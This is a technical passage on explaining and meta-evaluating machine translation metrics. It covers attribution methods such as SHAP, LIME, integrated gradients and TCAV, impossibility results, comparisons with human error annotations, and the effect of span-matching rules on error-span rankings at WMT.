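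Exact Shapley values need the score of every group of words, which for 20 words means more than a million runs. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples some of the groups and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but replaces the closeness weights with

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ (number of groups of size |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

This weight is infinite for the empty text and the full sentence, so the sum must match the metric exactly on both. When the fit includes all groups, the fitted numbers are the Shapley values.

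### A worked example

Suppose a metric scores a two-word translation 0 when both words are missing, 0.5 when either word is present alone, and 0.6 when both are present. The words' contributions overlap, since adding the second word raises the score by only 0.1.

Leave-one-out gives each word 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, for a total of 0.2, so most of the 0.6 score is assigned to neither word. The Shapley value averages a word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. A word adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so each word gets 0.3, and the two values add up to the full 0.6.

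A linear surrogate that gives all four versions equal weight has a slope of 0.3 for each word and an intercept of 0.1. It predicts 0.1 for the empty text, 0.4 for either word alone and 0.7 for both, and each prediction is off by 0.1. Its R², the share of the variation in the scores that it reproduces, is about 0.82.

LIME's closeness weights change this result. If a copy's weight halves with each missing word, the slope falls to about 0.23. If the empty text has no weight, the slope is 0.1, the same as leave-one-out. The metric is the same in each case, and only a setting of the explanation method changes.

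| Method | Number for each word | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.1 | The loss when this word goes and the other stays |
| Adding one word to an empty text | 0.5 | The gain when this word is the only one |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | The average gain over both orders |
| Linear surrogate, equal weights | 0.3 (intercept 0.1) | The slope that fits all four versions best |
| Linear surrogate, weight halved per missing word | 0.23 (intercept 0.18) | The slope that fits best near the full text |

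All of these numbers are correct. An editor who wants to know how much deleting one word would lower the score needs the 0.1, and someone who wants to divide the 0.6 fairly needs the 0.3. But no single row of the table shows that the words overlap. Together they score 0.4 less than the sum of their separate scores, which can only be seen from all four results. Leave-one-out is especially misleading here because it makes both words look unimportant, although the score is 0 when both are deleted.

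### Three choices behind 26 methods

In the example, the methods used the same four scores and differed only in how they summarised them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that this is typical. They described 26 existing methods by three choices: how the method removes features, what output it tracks and how it summarises the results. They also tried more than 60 new combinations, which was possible because the choices are independent.

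Covert and colleagues proved that several of the summaries are versions of LIME's weighted sum with different weights, provided there is no limit on the number of words. Giving weight only to the full sentence and the copies missing one word produces leave-one-out. Kernel SHAP's weights produce Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over all orders. Equal weights produce Banzhaf values, which average it over all groups of other words. Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same for two words, which is why the surrogate with equal weights also had slopes of 0.3, but they can differ in longer texts.

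How a method removes a word can matter more than how it summarises the effects of removal. It can delete the word, replace it with a neutral value, or average over replacements, drawn either from other texts or only from words that fit the remaining ones. Suppose that deleting *bekamen* lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6, while replacing it with verbs that fit the gap, such as *wurden*, gives 0.9 on average. Leave-one-out then gives *bekamen* +0.2 with deletion and −0.1 with replacement. The −0.1 is more useful for finding translation errors, because it shows that the metric scores the other verbs higher on average.

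Covert and colleagues favour replacements that fit the rest of the input, since only these respect both the laws of probability and the way features occur together in real data. But a feature can then get credit for what it reveals about other features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite earlier work in which SHAP with such replacements assigned large values to features that were irrelevant to the model. This would be a serious problem in a bias check. If a metric's scores depend on job titles but not on pronouns, and certain pronouns tend to occur with certain jobs, the explanation could wrongly attribute the scores to the pronouns.

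Researchers usually track the metric's score, but they could also track its error, the distance between the score and a human rating. The explanation would then show which words make the metric more or less accurate, which is closer to what a developer needs to diagnose problems. Averaging that error over a test set turns a local explanation into a global one, and the formulas for removal and summary stay the same.

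### Gradients and concept directions

A developer with access to a model's internals can use gradients instead of removing words. But a plain gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

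Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ and moves to the real input x in a straight line. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x)

In a text model the inputs are embeddings, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest all-zero embeddings as the baseline for integrated gradients. A word's attribution is usually the sum of the attributions for each coordinate of its embedding. The method takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, and the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's scores for the real input and the baseline.

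The two-word metric can be written as a smooth function, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.4x₁x₂, which gives the same four scores as before when each x is 1 for a word that is present and 0 for a missing one. With both words present, the gradient for each word is 0.1, which equals its leave-one-out score. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the straight line from both words missing to both present. This gives 0.3 for each word, which equals its Shapley value.

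Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can give different results. If a model returns the smaller of two inputs, and these rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, integrated gradients attribute the whole change in output to the input that reaches 1, while the Shapley value attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. They had also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then used four other sets of properties to prove that integrated gradients are unique. Such proofs are useful only if the user needs those properties.

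The baseline is an extra problem for metrics. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores close to zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the output. But metrics have no common zero, and some, like BERTScore, rarely give very low scores. If the baseline scores 0.7 and the translation 0.8, the attributions account for only the 0.1 difference.

Concept activation vectors replace single words with properties that people can name. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed the technique, called TCAV, on image classifiers. To find out whether a metric favours formal German, an analyst would collect formal translations and a random set, run both through the metric and record the values at one layer of its network. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets, and the concept vector v is the direction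 that leads most directly across the boundary to the formal side. For a translation x, the sensitivity to the concept is a directional derivative:

S(x) = (gradient of the output at that layer) · v

S(x) measures how fast the output rises as the layer's values move towards "formal". The TCAV score is the share of inputs for which S(x) is positive. Kim and colleagues calculate it for all inputs of one class, such as pictures of zebras. A metric has no classes, so the analyst would have to choose a set of translations instead.

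Even a random set of examples produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random examples, and reject the concept if the TCAV scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. This filters out meaningless vectors, but a vector that passes may still represent more than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were all pinstripes. A "formal German" vector might similarly also represent long sentences. The TCAV score also counts only the sign of the concept's effect on each input's output, not its size, so a score of 0.9 could come from a concept that hardly affects the output.

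TCAV also fits more than one category. It is a concept attribution method that uses a linear classifier and needs access to the network's layers. Kim and colleagues call it a global perturbation method, although it never alters a text.

### Scores that depend on two texts

In 2022, Leiter and colleagues pointed out a problem with additive methods such as LIME and SHAP. If these methods explain the translation and the reference together, matching words in the two texts can receive scores with opposite signs.

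Suppose that the translation and the reference each consist of the same single word, and the metric gives 1. It also gives 1 when both texts are empty, because they don't differ. It gives 0.4 when only the reference is empty and 0 when only the translation is empty. The Shapley value of the translation's word is the average of −0.6 (0.4 − 1) and +1 (1 − 0), which is 0.2. For the reference's word, it is the average of −1 (0 − 1) and +0.6 (1 − 0.4), which is −0.2. The translation's word therefore seems to help the score and the reference's word seems to harm it, even though the two words are identical.

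The baseline causes this. An empty translation usually scores low against a full reference, so the words of the translation can account for the score. Two empty texts match, so the baseline score is already high and the words have nothing left to account for. In the example, the numbers add up to 0 even though the translation is perfect.

The usual remedy is to leave the reference unchanged and explain only the translation. The translation's one word then gets 1, the full difference in score between an empty translation and the correct one. A developer can explain the reference separately to check whether the metric uses the right parts of it. Leave-one-out avoids the problem because it changes only one word at a time across the two texts.

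### What the impossibility theorems rule out

If either word alone scored 0.7 instead of 0.5 in the two-word example, the Shapley values would still be 0.3 each, because the words are interchangeable and split the same 0.6 equally. But deleting one word would raise the score by 0.1 instead of lowering it by 0.1. Someone who saw only the Shapley values couldn't tell the two metrics apart.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind. It covers methods with two properties:

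- A method is complete if its numbers add up to the model's output minus the average output on a baseline.
- It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The proof also needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a range of values around its current one, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. The second is that the class of possible models includes models that follow any proposed behaviour inside that neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues consider both assumptions mild and expect neural networks larger than toy examples to meet them.

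Near the input, a model's output might rise with the feature or fall. For any two such behaviours and any attribution value, the class contains a model with each behaviour that receives that value. The proof constructs these models by changing the model outside the neighbourhood until the sum has the required value. A test that uses only the attribution therefore can't distinguish the two models. If it flags every falling model with a probability of at least 80%, it also flags some rising model with a probability of at least 80%. In the theorem's terms, specificity can't exceed 1 minus sensitivity, which is what random guessing achieves.

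Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to two tasks that resemble diagnosis and bias detection. The first is to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, as when a loan applicant wants to know what to change, or a developer wants to know which changes to a translation would raise a metric's score. The second is to decide whether the output depends on a feature that it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray or, for a metric, the gender of a name. In both tasks, a complete and linear attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. An attribution of zero doesn't show that the metric ignores gender, and two metrics that treat gender alike near a given translation can receive different attributions for gender.

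This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce the models in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They altered one feature at a time, recorded how the network's output changed, and tested whether the attributions could be used to predict the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which describe the network only near the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat random guessing on images.

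None of the datasets contained text, so the results are only indirect evidence about metrics. The theorem covers features with a continuous range of values, and Bilodeau and colleagues could extend it to features with more than a few distinct values. Embedding coordinates are continuous, and the theorem also has a version for groups of features, so it applies to integrated gradients over a word's whole embedding. A word that is either present or deleted has only two states, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover SHAP with deletion, though the two-word example shows the same kind of failure there.

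The theorem shows that a method having both properties doesn't allow a user to infer how the model behaves. Researchers sometimes overstate this result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that it proves no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties all at once, but SHAP has both properties.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly extended the negative results. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction. They start with all the models that would give this prediction, then keep those for which the explanation method would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, measured by how well its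 members could fit random data.

By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. They become informative when the model is known to be simple, for example when its slopes and curvature are small or the tree is shallow. Guaranteeing that an explanation holds for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, instead of one, also makes it informative. The theory covers tabular data, but a metric developer could similarly check whether an explanation stays the same for close paraphrases of the translation.

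Bilodeau and colleagues, by contrast, found that gradients work perfectly for small enough changes. The results are compatible because a gradient gives the exact slope at one point, but an unrestricted function can do anything a short distance away. Günther and colleagues also use a strict standard, which an explanation can fail even if it rules out many models, because the remaining set may be no less complex. A developer who only needs the slope at that point still learns something from a gradient.

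*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which the exact SHAP score is zero for the only feature relevant to the prediction. Some of the examples use regression models, which return a number, as metrics do. Because the scores are exact, better sampling wouldn't fix this.

When features are strongly correlated, several models may be about equally accurate while relying on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, in this case, no ranking of features from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The result is one of 305 theorems formalised in the proof checker Lean. If a developer retrains a metric and gets a different ranking of words, neither ranking is necessarily a mistake. The result doesn't imply that SHAP miscalculates anything for a given model.

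*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that attributing an output to input features, to training data or to internal components relies on the same core techniques. For a metric such as COMET, these techniques could identify a word in the translation that lowered the score, or the human ratings in the training data that led the metric to penalise that word.

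Sarpong and Commey trace differences between attribution methods to five choices: what a missing feature means, which baseline to use, which path to follow from that baseline, which altered copies of the input count as close to the original, and what quantity a method passes back through the network's layers. They propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report these choices along with the numbers. A report on a metric would also need to state which of its input texts the method altered.

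### Querying the metric directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also identify questions that have reliable answers. If the model is linear, all the methods they consider recover its behaviour. For very small changes to the input, the plain gradient is enough. For anything else, they recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model on many altered inputs.

They prove that this works for detecting whether an output depends on a feature, provided that the output can't change faster than a known rate L. The user picks n random values of the feature within a distance δ and reports a dependence if any of them moves the output by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence of the required size with a probability of at least

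1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

More queries bring this as close to certainty as the user likes, but the number needed can be large. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 queries to detect, with a success rate above 90%, whether a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

Questions about a metric are often narrower, such as whether it favours male names. A developer can test this by swapping the names in a set of translations and comparing the scores, which takes two runs per translation. Leave-one-out also works this way, and measures exactly the effect of deleting one word. An attribution can still help by suggesting which words to change, as long as the developer then changes them and reruns the metric.

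## Comparing word-level explanations with human error marks

To check word scores for translation metrics, researchers usually take a metric that scores whole sentences, attribute each score to the words of the translation, and compare these attributions with the words that people marked as wrong. This doesn't involve editing the translation. If a metric gives "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert" a lower score because of the verb, the attribution should single out *bekamen*.

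In 2021, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras applied this design to quality estimation models. They reasoned that a model that predicts sentence quality well must rely on translation errors, as a person would, and found that word scores extracted from such models could help locate those errors. Researchers could therefore find wrong words with little or no word-level training data. They could also test how plausible the explanations were by treating the human marks as the correct answer.

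### Three measures of agreement

An attribution method gives every word a number, whereas an annotator either marks a word or doesn't. The usual measures therefore look only at how the method ranks the words within a sentence:

- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing gives about 0.5.
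- Average precision goes down the ranking, notes at each marked word what share of the words so far are marked, and averages these shares.
- Recall at top k is the share of the marked words that are among the k highest-ranked words, where k is the number of marked words.

If an annotator marks only *bekamen*, and a method ranks *kompliziert* first, *bekamen* second and the other two words below them, the AUC is 2/3 because *bekamen* outranks two of the three correct words. Average precision is 1/2 and recall at top 1 is 0, so the same ranking can look decent or like a complete failure depending on the metric.

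### The Eval4NLP competition of 2021

Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, turned this design into a competition. They collected 4,590 translations from Estonian and Romanian into English, from Russian into German, and from German into Chinese. Up to four annotators scored each translation on a slider and highlighted the words that justified their score. A word counted as wrong if most annotators highlighted it.

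One system translated a Romanian sentence as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". The translation should have said that the troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians. All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", two highlighted "Austria" and "in", and one highlighted the date. Older datasets, which took their labels from corrected translations, label every word of this sentence as wrong because the corrector moved the date to the front.

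The annotators agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.45 and 0.67 for words in the translation, compared with 0.25 to 0.34 in an earlier study of detailed MQM marks. But the design has two gaps. Annotators couldn't highlight a word missing from the translation, although they could mark the untranslated word in the source. The organisers also left out translations with perfect scores, so no method had to recognise that a sentence contained no errors.

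Teams in the main track could not use human word-level labels. The table gives the AUC for words in the translation.

| Method | Word-level training | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubino, Fujita and Marie: metric embeddings | Synthetic labels | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Treviso and colleagues: second entry | Human labels | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
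| Treviso and colleagues: scaled attention | None | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Leiter: word similarities | None | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Baseline: XMoverScore with SHAP | None | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Baseline: TransQuest with LIME | None | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Random numbers | None | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Attention weights worked best of the attribution methods that Treviso and colleagues tried. They multiplied each weight by the length of the word vector it applies to, because a large weight on a very short vector adds little.

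The overall winners, Rubino, Fujita and Marie, made their own training data. They translated public texts that already had human translations, scored the output with three older metrics, and labelled words that didn't align with the human translation as wrong. Their model learns a vector, called a metric embedding, for each of the three metrics, and uses the attention between these vectors and the words as word scores. Because the model is trained to match these word scores to the synthetic labels, it is closer to an error detector than to an explanation of an existing metric.

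Leiter used the word similarities that metrics like BERTScore already compute, assuming that a word with no good match in the source is probably wrong. Applying SHAP to XMoverScore, a metric of this kind, mostly worked much worse than using its similarities directly.

### Why LIME did poorly

The LIME baseline explained TransQuest, a trained quality estimation model. The organisers reversed LIME's numbers so that the words that lowered TransQuest's score most would rank highest. The results were probably weak because deleting a wrong word doesn't correct the sentence. As with leave-one-out, deleting *bekamen* may lower the score further, so LIME would give it a positive weight and the reversed ranking would put it near the bottom. The AUC of 0.40 for Russian–German, which is worse than guessing, is consistent with this explanation, though Fomicheva and colleagues did not test it.

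They do suggest a reason for another weak result, the AUC of only 0.51 to 0.68 that a team from Darmstadt reached with its submission, a combination of gradient methods. The team calculated the gradients at the embedding layer, where the network hasn't yet mixed in information from the surrounding words. *Bekamen* is a valid German word and is wrong only in its context, so this layer is a poor place to look for the error.

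A model's accuracy in scoring sentences was a poor guide to its accuracy in scoring words. On Romanian–English, TransQuest with LIME and the scaled-attention entry both had a correlation of 0.90 with human sentence scores, but their word-level AUCs were 0.63 and 0.88. On German–Chinese, the winning entry's word scores matched human marks closely, with an AUC of 0.85, even though its sentence scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with human scores.

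### Later tests with MQM marks and critical errors

*TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) recounts that WMT adopted MQM annotations as the standard for sentence and word predictions in its 2022 quality estimation task. One subtask again asked teams to explain sentence scores. The CometKiwi team had the best results in almost all language pairs and found that combining attention with gradients worked best. The combination makes sense because attention shows how much of a word the network uses, while the gradient shows whether this affects the score.

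In 2023, Rei and colleagues compared several attribution methods on trained metrics such as COMET. They checked the word scores against MQM marks and against critical errors that software had inserted into translations, such as a changed number or name. With inserted errors, the experimenter knows which words are wrong without relying on an annotator. They concluded that the metrics use word-level information that can be traced to translation errors. However, inserted errors are often more conspicuous than natural ones. A match with their position is also still only evidence of plausibility.

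### Agreement without faithfulness

An experiment by Leiter and colleagues in 2022 is evidence against treating a high AUC as a sign that an explanation is faithful. They used METEOR, an older metric that matches the words of a translation with those of a reference, allowing for word stems and synonyms. They supplied machine translations instead of human references and explained the scores with SHAP. On average, the AUC was 0.21 higher than for TransQuest with LIME, although METEOR scored sentences less accurately in most language pairs.

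METEOR probably did well because deleting a mismatched word raises its score. If the machine-made reference is "Die Dinge wurden kompliziert", three of the translation's four words match. Deleting *bekamen* raises the share of matching words from 3/4 to 1, while the share of the reference that they cover stays at 3/4. The score goes up, and SHAP correctly gives *bekamen* a negative value. But this happens only because the system that produced the reference chose a different verb. If that system had also written *bekamen*, METEOR would have counted the error as a match. METEOR would also have penalised a correct translation if the reference had used a correct but unrelated phrase.

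The explanation of METEOR may well be faithful, but the AUC doesn't show that it is. A low AUC is just as hard to interpret, because LIME may have misrepresented TransQuest, or TransQuest may have relied on words that people didn't mark. In the second case, a faithful explanation would differ from the annotators' marks, and a developer would want to see that difference. The experiment changed the metric and the attribution method at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. SHAP alone is unlikely to account for it, since it averaged an AUC of only 0.59 with XMoverScore at Eval4NLP.

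### From attribution to error spans

If the aim is to find wrong words, a model can learn to mark them directly. In 2023, WMT introduced a task in which systems had to predict error spans instead of labelling each word as good or bad. xCOMET and GEMBA-MQM do this, as do several other systems:

- InstructScore is a fine-tuned language model that writes a short report on each error, including its type, location and severity.
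- AutoMQM, like GEMBA-MQM, prompts a large language model to list errors in the style of MQM.
- GemSpanEval is a version of Google's Gemma 3 that Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, fine-tuned to predict spans, severities and categories.

Such a model can return an empty list to show that it found no errors, which a ranking of words can't do. It can also distinguish minor errors from major ones. But language models are bad at counting characters, so their developers need another way to locate each error. Quoting the wrong word isn't always enough, because a word like *die* may occur a dozen times in a long German text. GemSpanEval adds neighbouring words until the quoted text is unique. AIP, a 2025 entry that uses OpenAI's reasoning models, copies the translation and inserts numbered tags around each error, with an empty pair of tags where something is missing.

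Whether the spans explain the score depends on how the system produces it. GEMBA-MQM calculates the score from the listed errors. Under WMT's 2026 conversion, one major error on *bekamen* gives 90 and one minor error gives 97.5. The spans and the weights account for the score completely, and removing the mark would raise it to 100. They don't explain why the model marked *bekamen*. It may have detected the false friend, or it may tend to mark a verb in every short sentence. To find out, a researcher still has to test the step that produces the marks.

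xCOMET's score depends at least partly on a separate prediction, so its spans can disagree with its score. Even a system that calculates everything from one list may leave a gap. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a system that runs GPT-4.1 mini three times over each translation and merges the errors into one list. The spans, the score and a label for error-free sentences all come from this list. However, some consistency errors involve several separate places in the text, and the system leaves these out of the spans if it can't give them a single position. A user could then see a lowered score with no mark to account for it.

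MQM-APE checks each mark by having a model correct the error, and keeps the mark only if a comparison of the two versions favours the correction. For *bekamen*, this means trying *wurden*, which LIME never does. The check can remove marks on errors that don't affect quality, but a model also judges the comparison, so it could share the first model's mistakes.

### How the matching rule changes the result

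Comparing two sets of spans is harder than comparing labels for single words, because spans can overlap partly or be split differently. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) examines the rules researchers have used for this comparison. All of them calculate precision (how much of what the system marked is right), recall (how much the system found of what people marked) and the F-score, which combines the two.

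Their example is the translation "The quick brown fox jumps". The annotator marks "The", "quick" and "fox" as three separate errors. The system marks two errors, "The quick" (nine characters, including the space) and "fox".

With exact matching, only "fox" matches, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3. If any overlap is enough but each span can match only one other, "The quick" matches either "The" or "quick", so precision is 1 and recall is 2/3.

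Perrella and colleagues recommend a rule that gives partial credit. It pairs each span with at most one other, using the pairs that give the highest F-score. Here it pairs "The quick" with "quick", which covers five of the longer span's nine characters. Precision is the average of 5/9 and 1, or 7/9. Recall is 2/3, because "The" has no partner.

WMT's 2025 rule counts characters instead of errors. The system marked 12 characters, 11 of which are in the annotator's spans, so precision is 11/12. Those 11 are all the characters the annotator marked, so recall is 1.

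| Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 |
| Any overlap, one-to-one | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Partial credit, one-to-one | 7/9 | 2/3 | 0.72 |
| Best match for each span (WMT 2019 and 2020) | 7/9 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Character counts (WMT 2025) | 11/12 | 1 | 0.96 |

The same marks can thus score 0.40 or 0.96. Counting characters measures only whether the system marked the right places. A system could get a perfect score by marking each of the 11 characters as a separate error, although under MQM a translation with 11 errors is much worse than one with three. Counting characters also gives long errors more weight than short ones, whereas MQM weights errors by severity.

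Perrella and colleagues tested the rules by making systems' predictions less precise, lengthening every predicted span by a few characters at each end. Under the any-overlap rule, the F-score rose because longer spans are more likely to touch an error. Under exact matching, it fell almost to zero immediately. That rule is too strict for this task, because annotators disagree about where an error begins. With partial credit, the F-score fell gradually.

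They also deleted some of the predicted errors at random. This should lower the F-score, and it did when they calculated one score over the whole test set (micro-averaging). But when they scored each translation separately and averaged the results (macro-averaging), the F-score rose. In the MQM test sets they used, 19 to 77 percent of translations have no marked errors, and a system that marks nothing gets a perfect score on each of these.

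These choices change the ranking of real systems. The table shows the places of five of the 13 systems that Perrella and colleagues ranked on the MQM part of the WMT 2025 data.

| System | Exact, micro | Any overlap, micro | Partial credit, micro | WMT 2025 rule, micro | Partial credit, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235b | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| GemSpanEval without references | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
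| xCOMET-XXL | 11 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| AIP, secondary entry | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| AutoLQA-4.1 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 1 |

AutoLQA-4.1, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 model, ranks last under three of the four matching rules when scores are micro-averaged, but first when they are macro-averaged. It found only about 6 percent of the errors, so its macro-averaged score benefits from the many translations that contain no errors. A claim that one system locates errors better than another means little without the matching rule and averaging method.

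### Results from WMT 2025

Lavie and colleagues used character counts with micro-averaging as the official measure for 2025 and gave half credit for a correct location with the wrong severity. On a scale from 0 to 100, GemSpanEval had the highest average F-score of the main entries and baselines, at 13.5. The larger xCOMET model followed with 12.6, and AIP had 11.6. With macro-averaging, AIP came first at 30.3 and GemSpanEval last at 13.5.

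For 14 language pairs, the organisers had a second set of human annotations, which they scored like a system's output. They report an average of 47.5 for this set, although the scores they list for the 14 pairs average only 40. Both figures are far above the systems' scores, but the second set's scores varied widely between languages. It scored 93 for English–Maasai and 78 for English–Egyptian Arabic, where annotators often marked a whole segment as wrong because it was nonsense or in the wrong dialect, and two annotators who both do this agree almost perfectly. For English–Chinese and English–Japanese, the second set scored only 12, and AIP was close behind at 9 and 10.

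Perrella and colleagues add that the same person may have annotated some of these translations twice, which would make human agreement look higher than it is.

The two papers also report different results for AIP. Lavie and colleagues found high recall and low precision, which surprised them because AIP's prompt tells the model to mark only errors it is sure of. For the main AIP entry on the two language pairs with MQM marks, their figures average about 7 for precision and 34 for recall. Perrella and colleagues report 35 for precision and 10 for recall on the same data. The papers' rules differ, but the figures are so nearly reversed that one paper may have swapped the precision and recall labels. Perrella and colleagues' figures fit the prompt better. Swapping the labels would not change the F-scores.

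### How well people agree with each other

A fairer comparison needs translations that several people annotated. Perrella and colleagues used MQM data from 2022 and 2023 with three sets of error marks for each translation. They treated one set as correct and scored the other two sets and four language models against it, using partial credit and micro-averaging.

| Data | Human F-scores | Best model |
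|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 43.6 and 41.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 31.1 |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | 27.5 and 30.0 | Qwen3 235b, 29.9 |
| English–German, 2023 | 36.7 and 38.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32.4 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 39.8 and 42.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 40.0 |

The models were clearly worse than people on English–German and about level with them on the other two language pairs. No human set had an F-score above 44, so a system that scores 30 may be closer to the practical limit than it sounds. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

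An earlier study with the same annotations found that automatic metrics match or beat people at scoring whole translations. Perrella and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a score can be right even when the wrong word is marked. If a model overlooks *bekamen* and marks *Dinge* with the same severity, the MQM score is the same as if it had found the real error. Someone who checks only the score would miss the mistake, and the highlighted word would mislead a translator.

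In 2025, Sarti and colleagues studied annotator disagreement using 14 methods for finding wrong words in 12 translation directions. Many of the methods used signals from inside the translation model, such as its uncertainty about each word, and needed no training on human labels. Using several sets of human marks for the same translations, they found that evaluating a method against a single annotator is unreliable. They also found that trained methods had difficulty where the labels were uncertain. An AUC or F-score based on one set of marks therefore partly measures how closely a method agrees with that annotator.

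The annotation scheme also affects how well a system appears to find errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares error marks by highly skilled professional translators with those from WMT's own Error Span Annotation. The professionals' marks covered 90 percent of the WMT errors, but the WMT marks covered only 21 percent of the professionals'. xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA-MQM covered 81 to 85 percent of the WMT errors but only 33 to 44 percent of the professionals'. The same systems seem to find most errors or fewer than half, depending on who marked them. Longer spans also tend to raise coverage, and false alarms don't lower it, so the higher figures don't show that the systems' marks are precise.

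Precision also depends on how many errors the annotators mark, because a real error they missed counts as a false positive when a system finds it. When Perrella and colleagues moved from the MQM part of the 2025 data to the Error Span Annotation part, the average precision of the submitted systems fell from 21.6 to 10.2. The language pairs were different, but annotators also tend to mark fewer errors under the simpler Error Span Annotation scheme.

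### Error-span evaluation in 2026

WMT adopted the partial-credit rule with micro-averaging for its 2026 task and added weights for severity. A minor error counts a quarter as much as a major one, and a match with the wrong severity earns less credit. WMT (2026) also introduced a separate task in which systems only detect whether a translation contains errors. The 2021 competition had excluded error-free translations.

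The WMT26 conference took place in Budapest in October 2026. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the organisers' findings with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". This claim covers the whole evaluation task, including sentence scores, so it doesn't by itself show that small models have become good at locating errors.

Other work from 2026 treats human marks with more caution. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) uses MQM data with two or three independent rounds of annotation, which makes it possible to judge a person and a model by the same standard. *North Small Translate* (2026), on Cohere's translation model, reports that training on human error marks alone was only marginally better than the baseline. The developers suspect that the marks were inconsistent, and trained instead on marks that a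 strong LLM judge had made on real translation errors. A model trained this way learns to match the judge, so its agreement with people depends on how well the judge agrees with them.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares error spans from LLM judges and xCOMET-XXL with expert marks on translated benchmark questions. It also found that language models answered less accurately when the translation contained errors, even after the researchers accounted for how well the models did on the English questions. Measuring an outcome outside the annotation, such as answer accuracy, can show that marked errors matter, which comparing two sets of marks can't do. Neither this outcome nor agreement with annotators shows what lowered a metric's score.

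## Diagnosing metrics by controlled changes to the text

A perturbation test deliberately changes one property of a text and can show what raises or lowers a metric's score, which agreement with annotators doesn't show. If correcting the verb *bekamen* to *wurden* leaves the score at 0.8, the metric has failed to penalize the wrong verb in this sentence. If the same thing happens with a hundred other wrong verbs, the developer has found a specific weakness.

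This reasoning works only if nothing else changes. Suppose the researcher corrects the verb but also drops the full stop, and the score stays the same. The metric may be insensitive to both changes, or the corrected verb may have raised the score by as much as the missing full stop lowered it.

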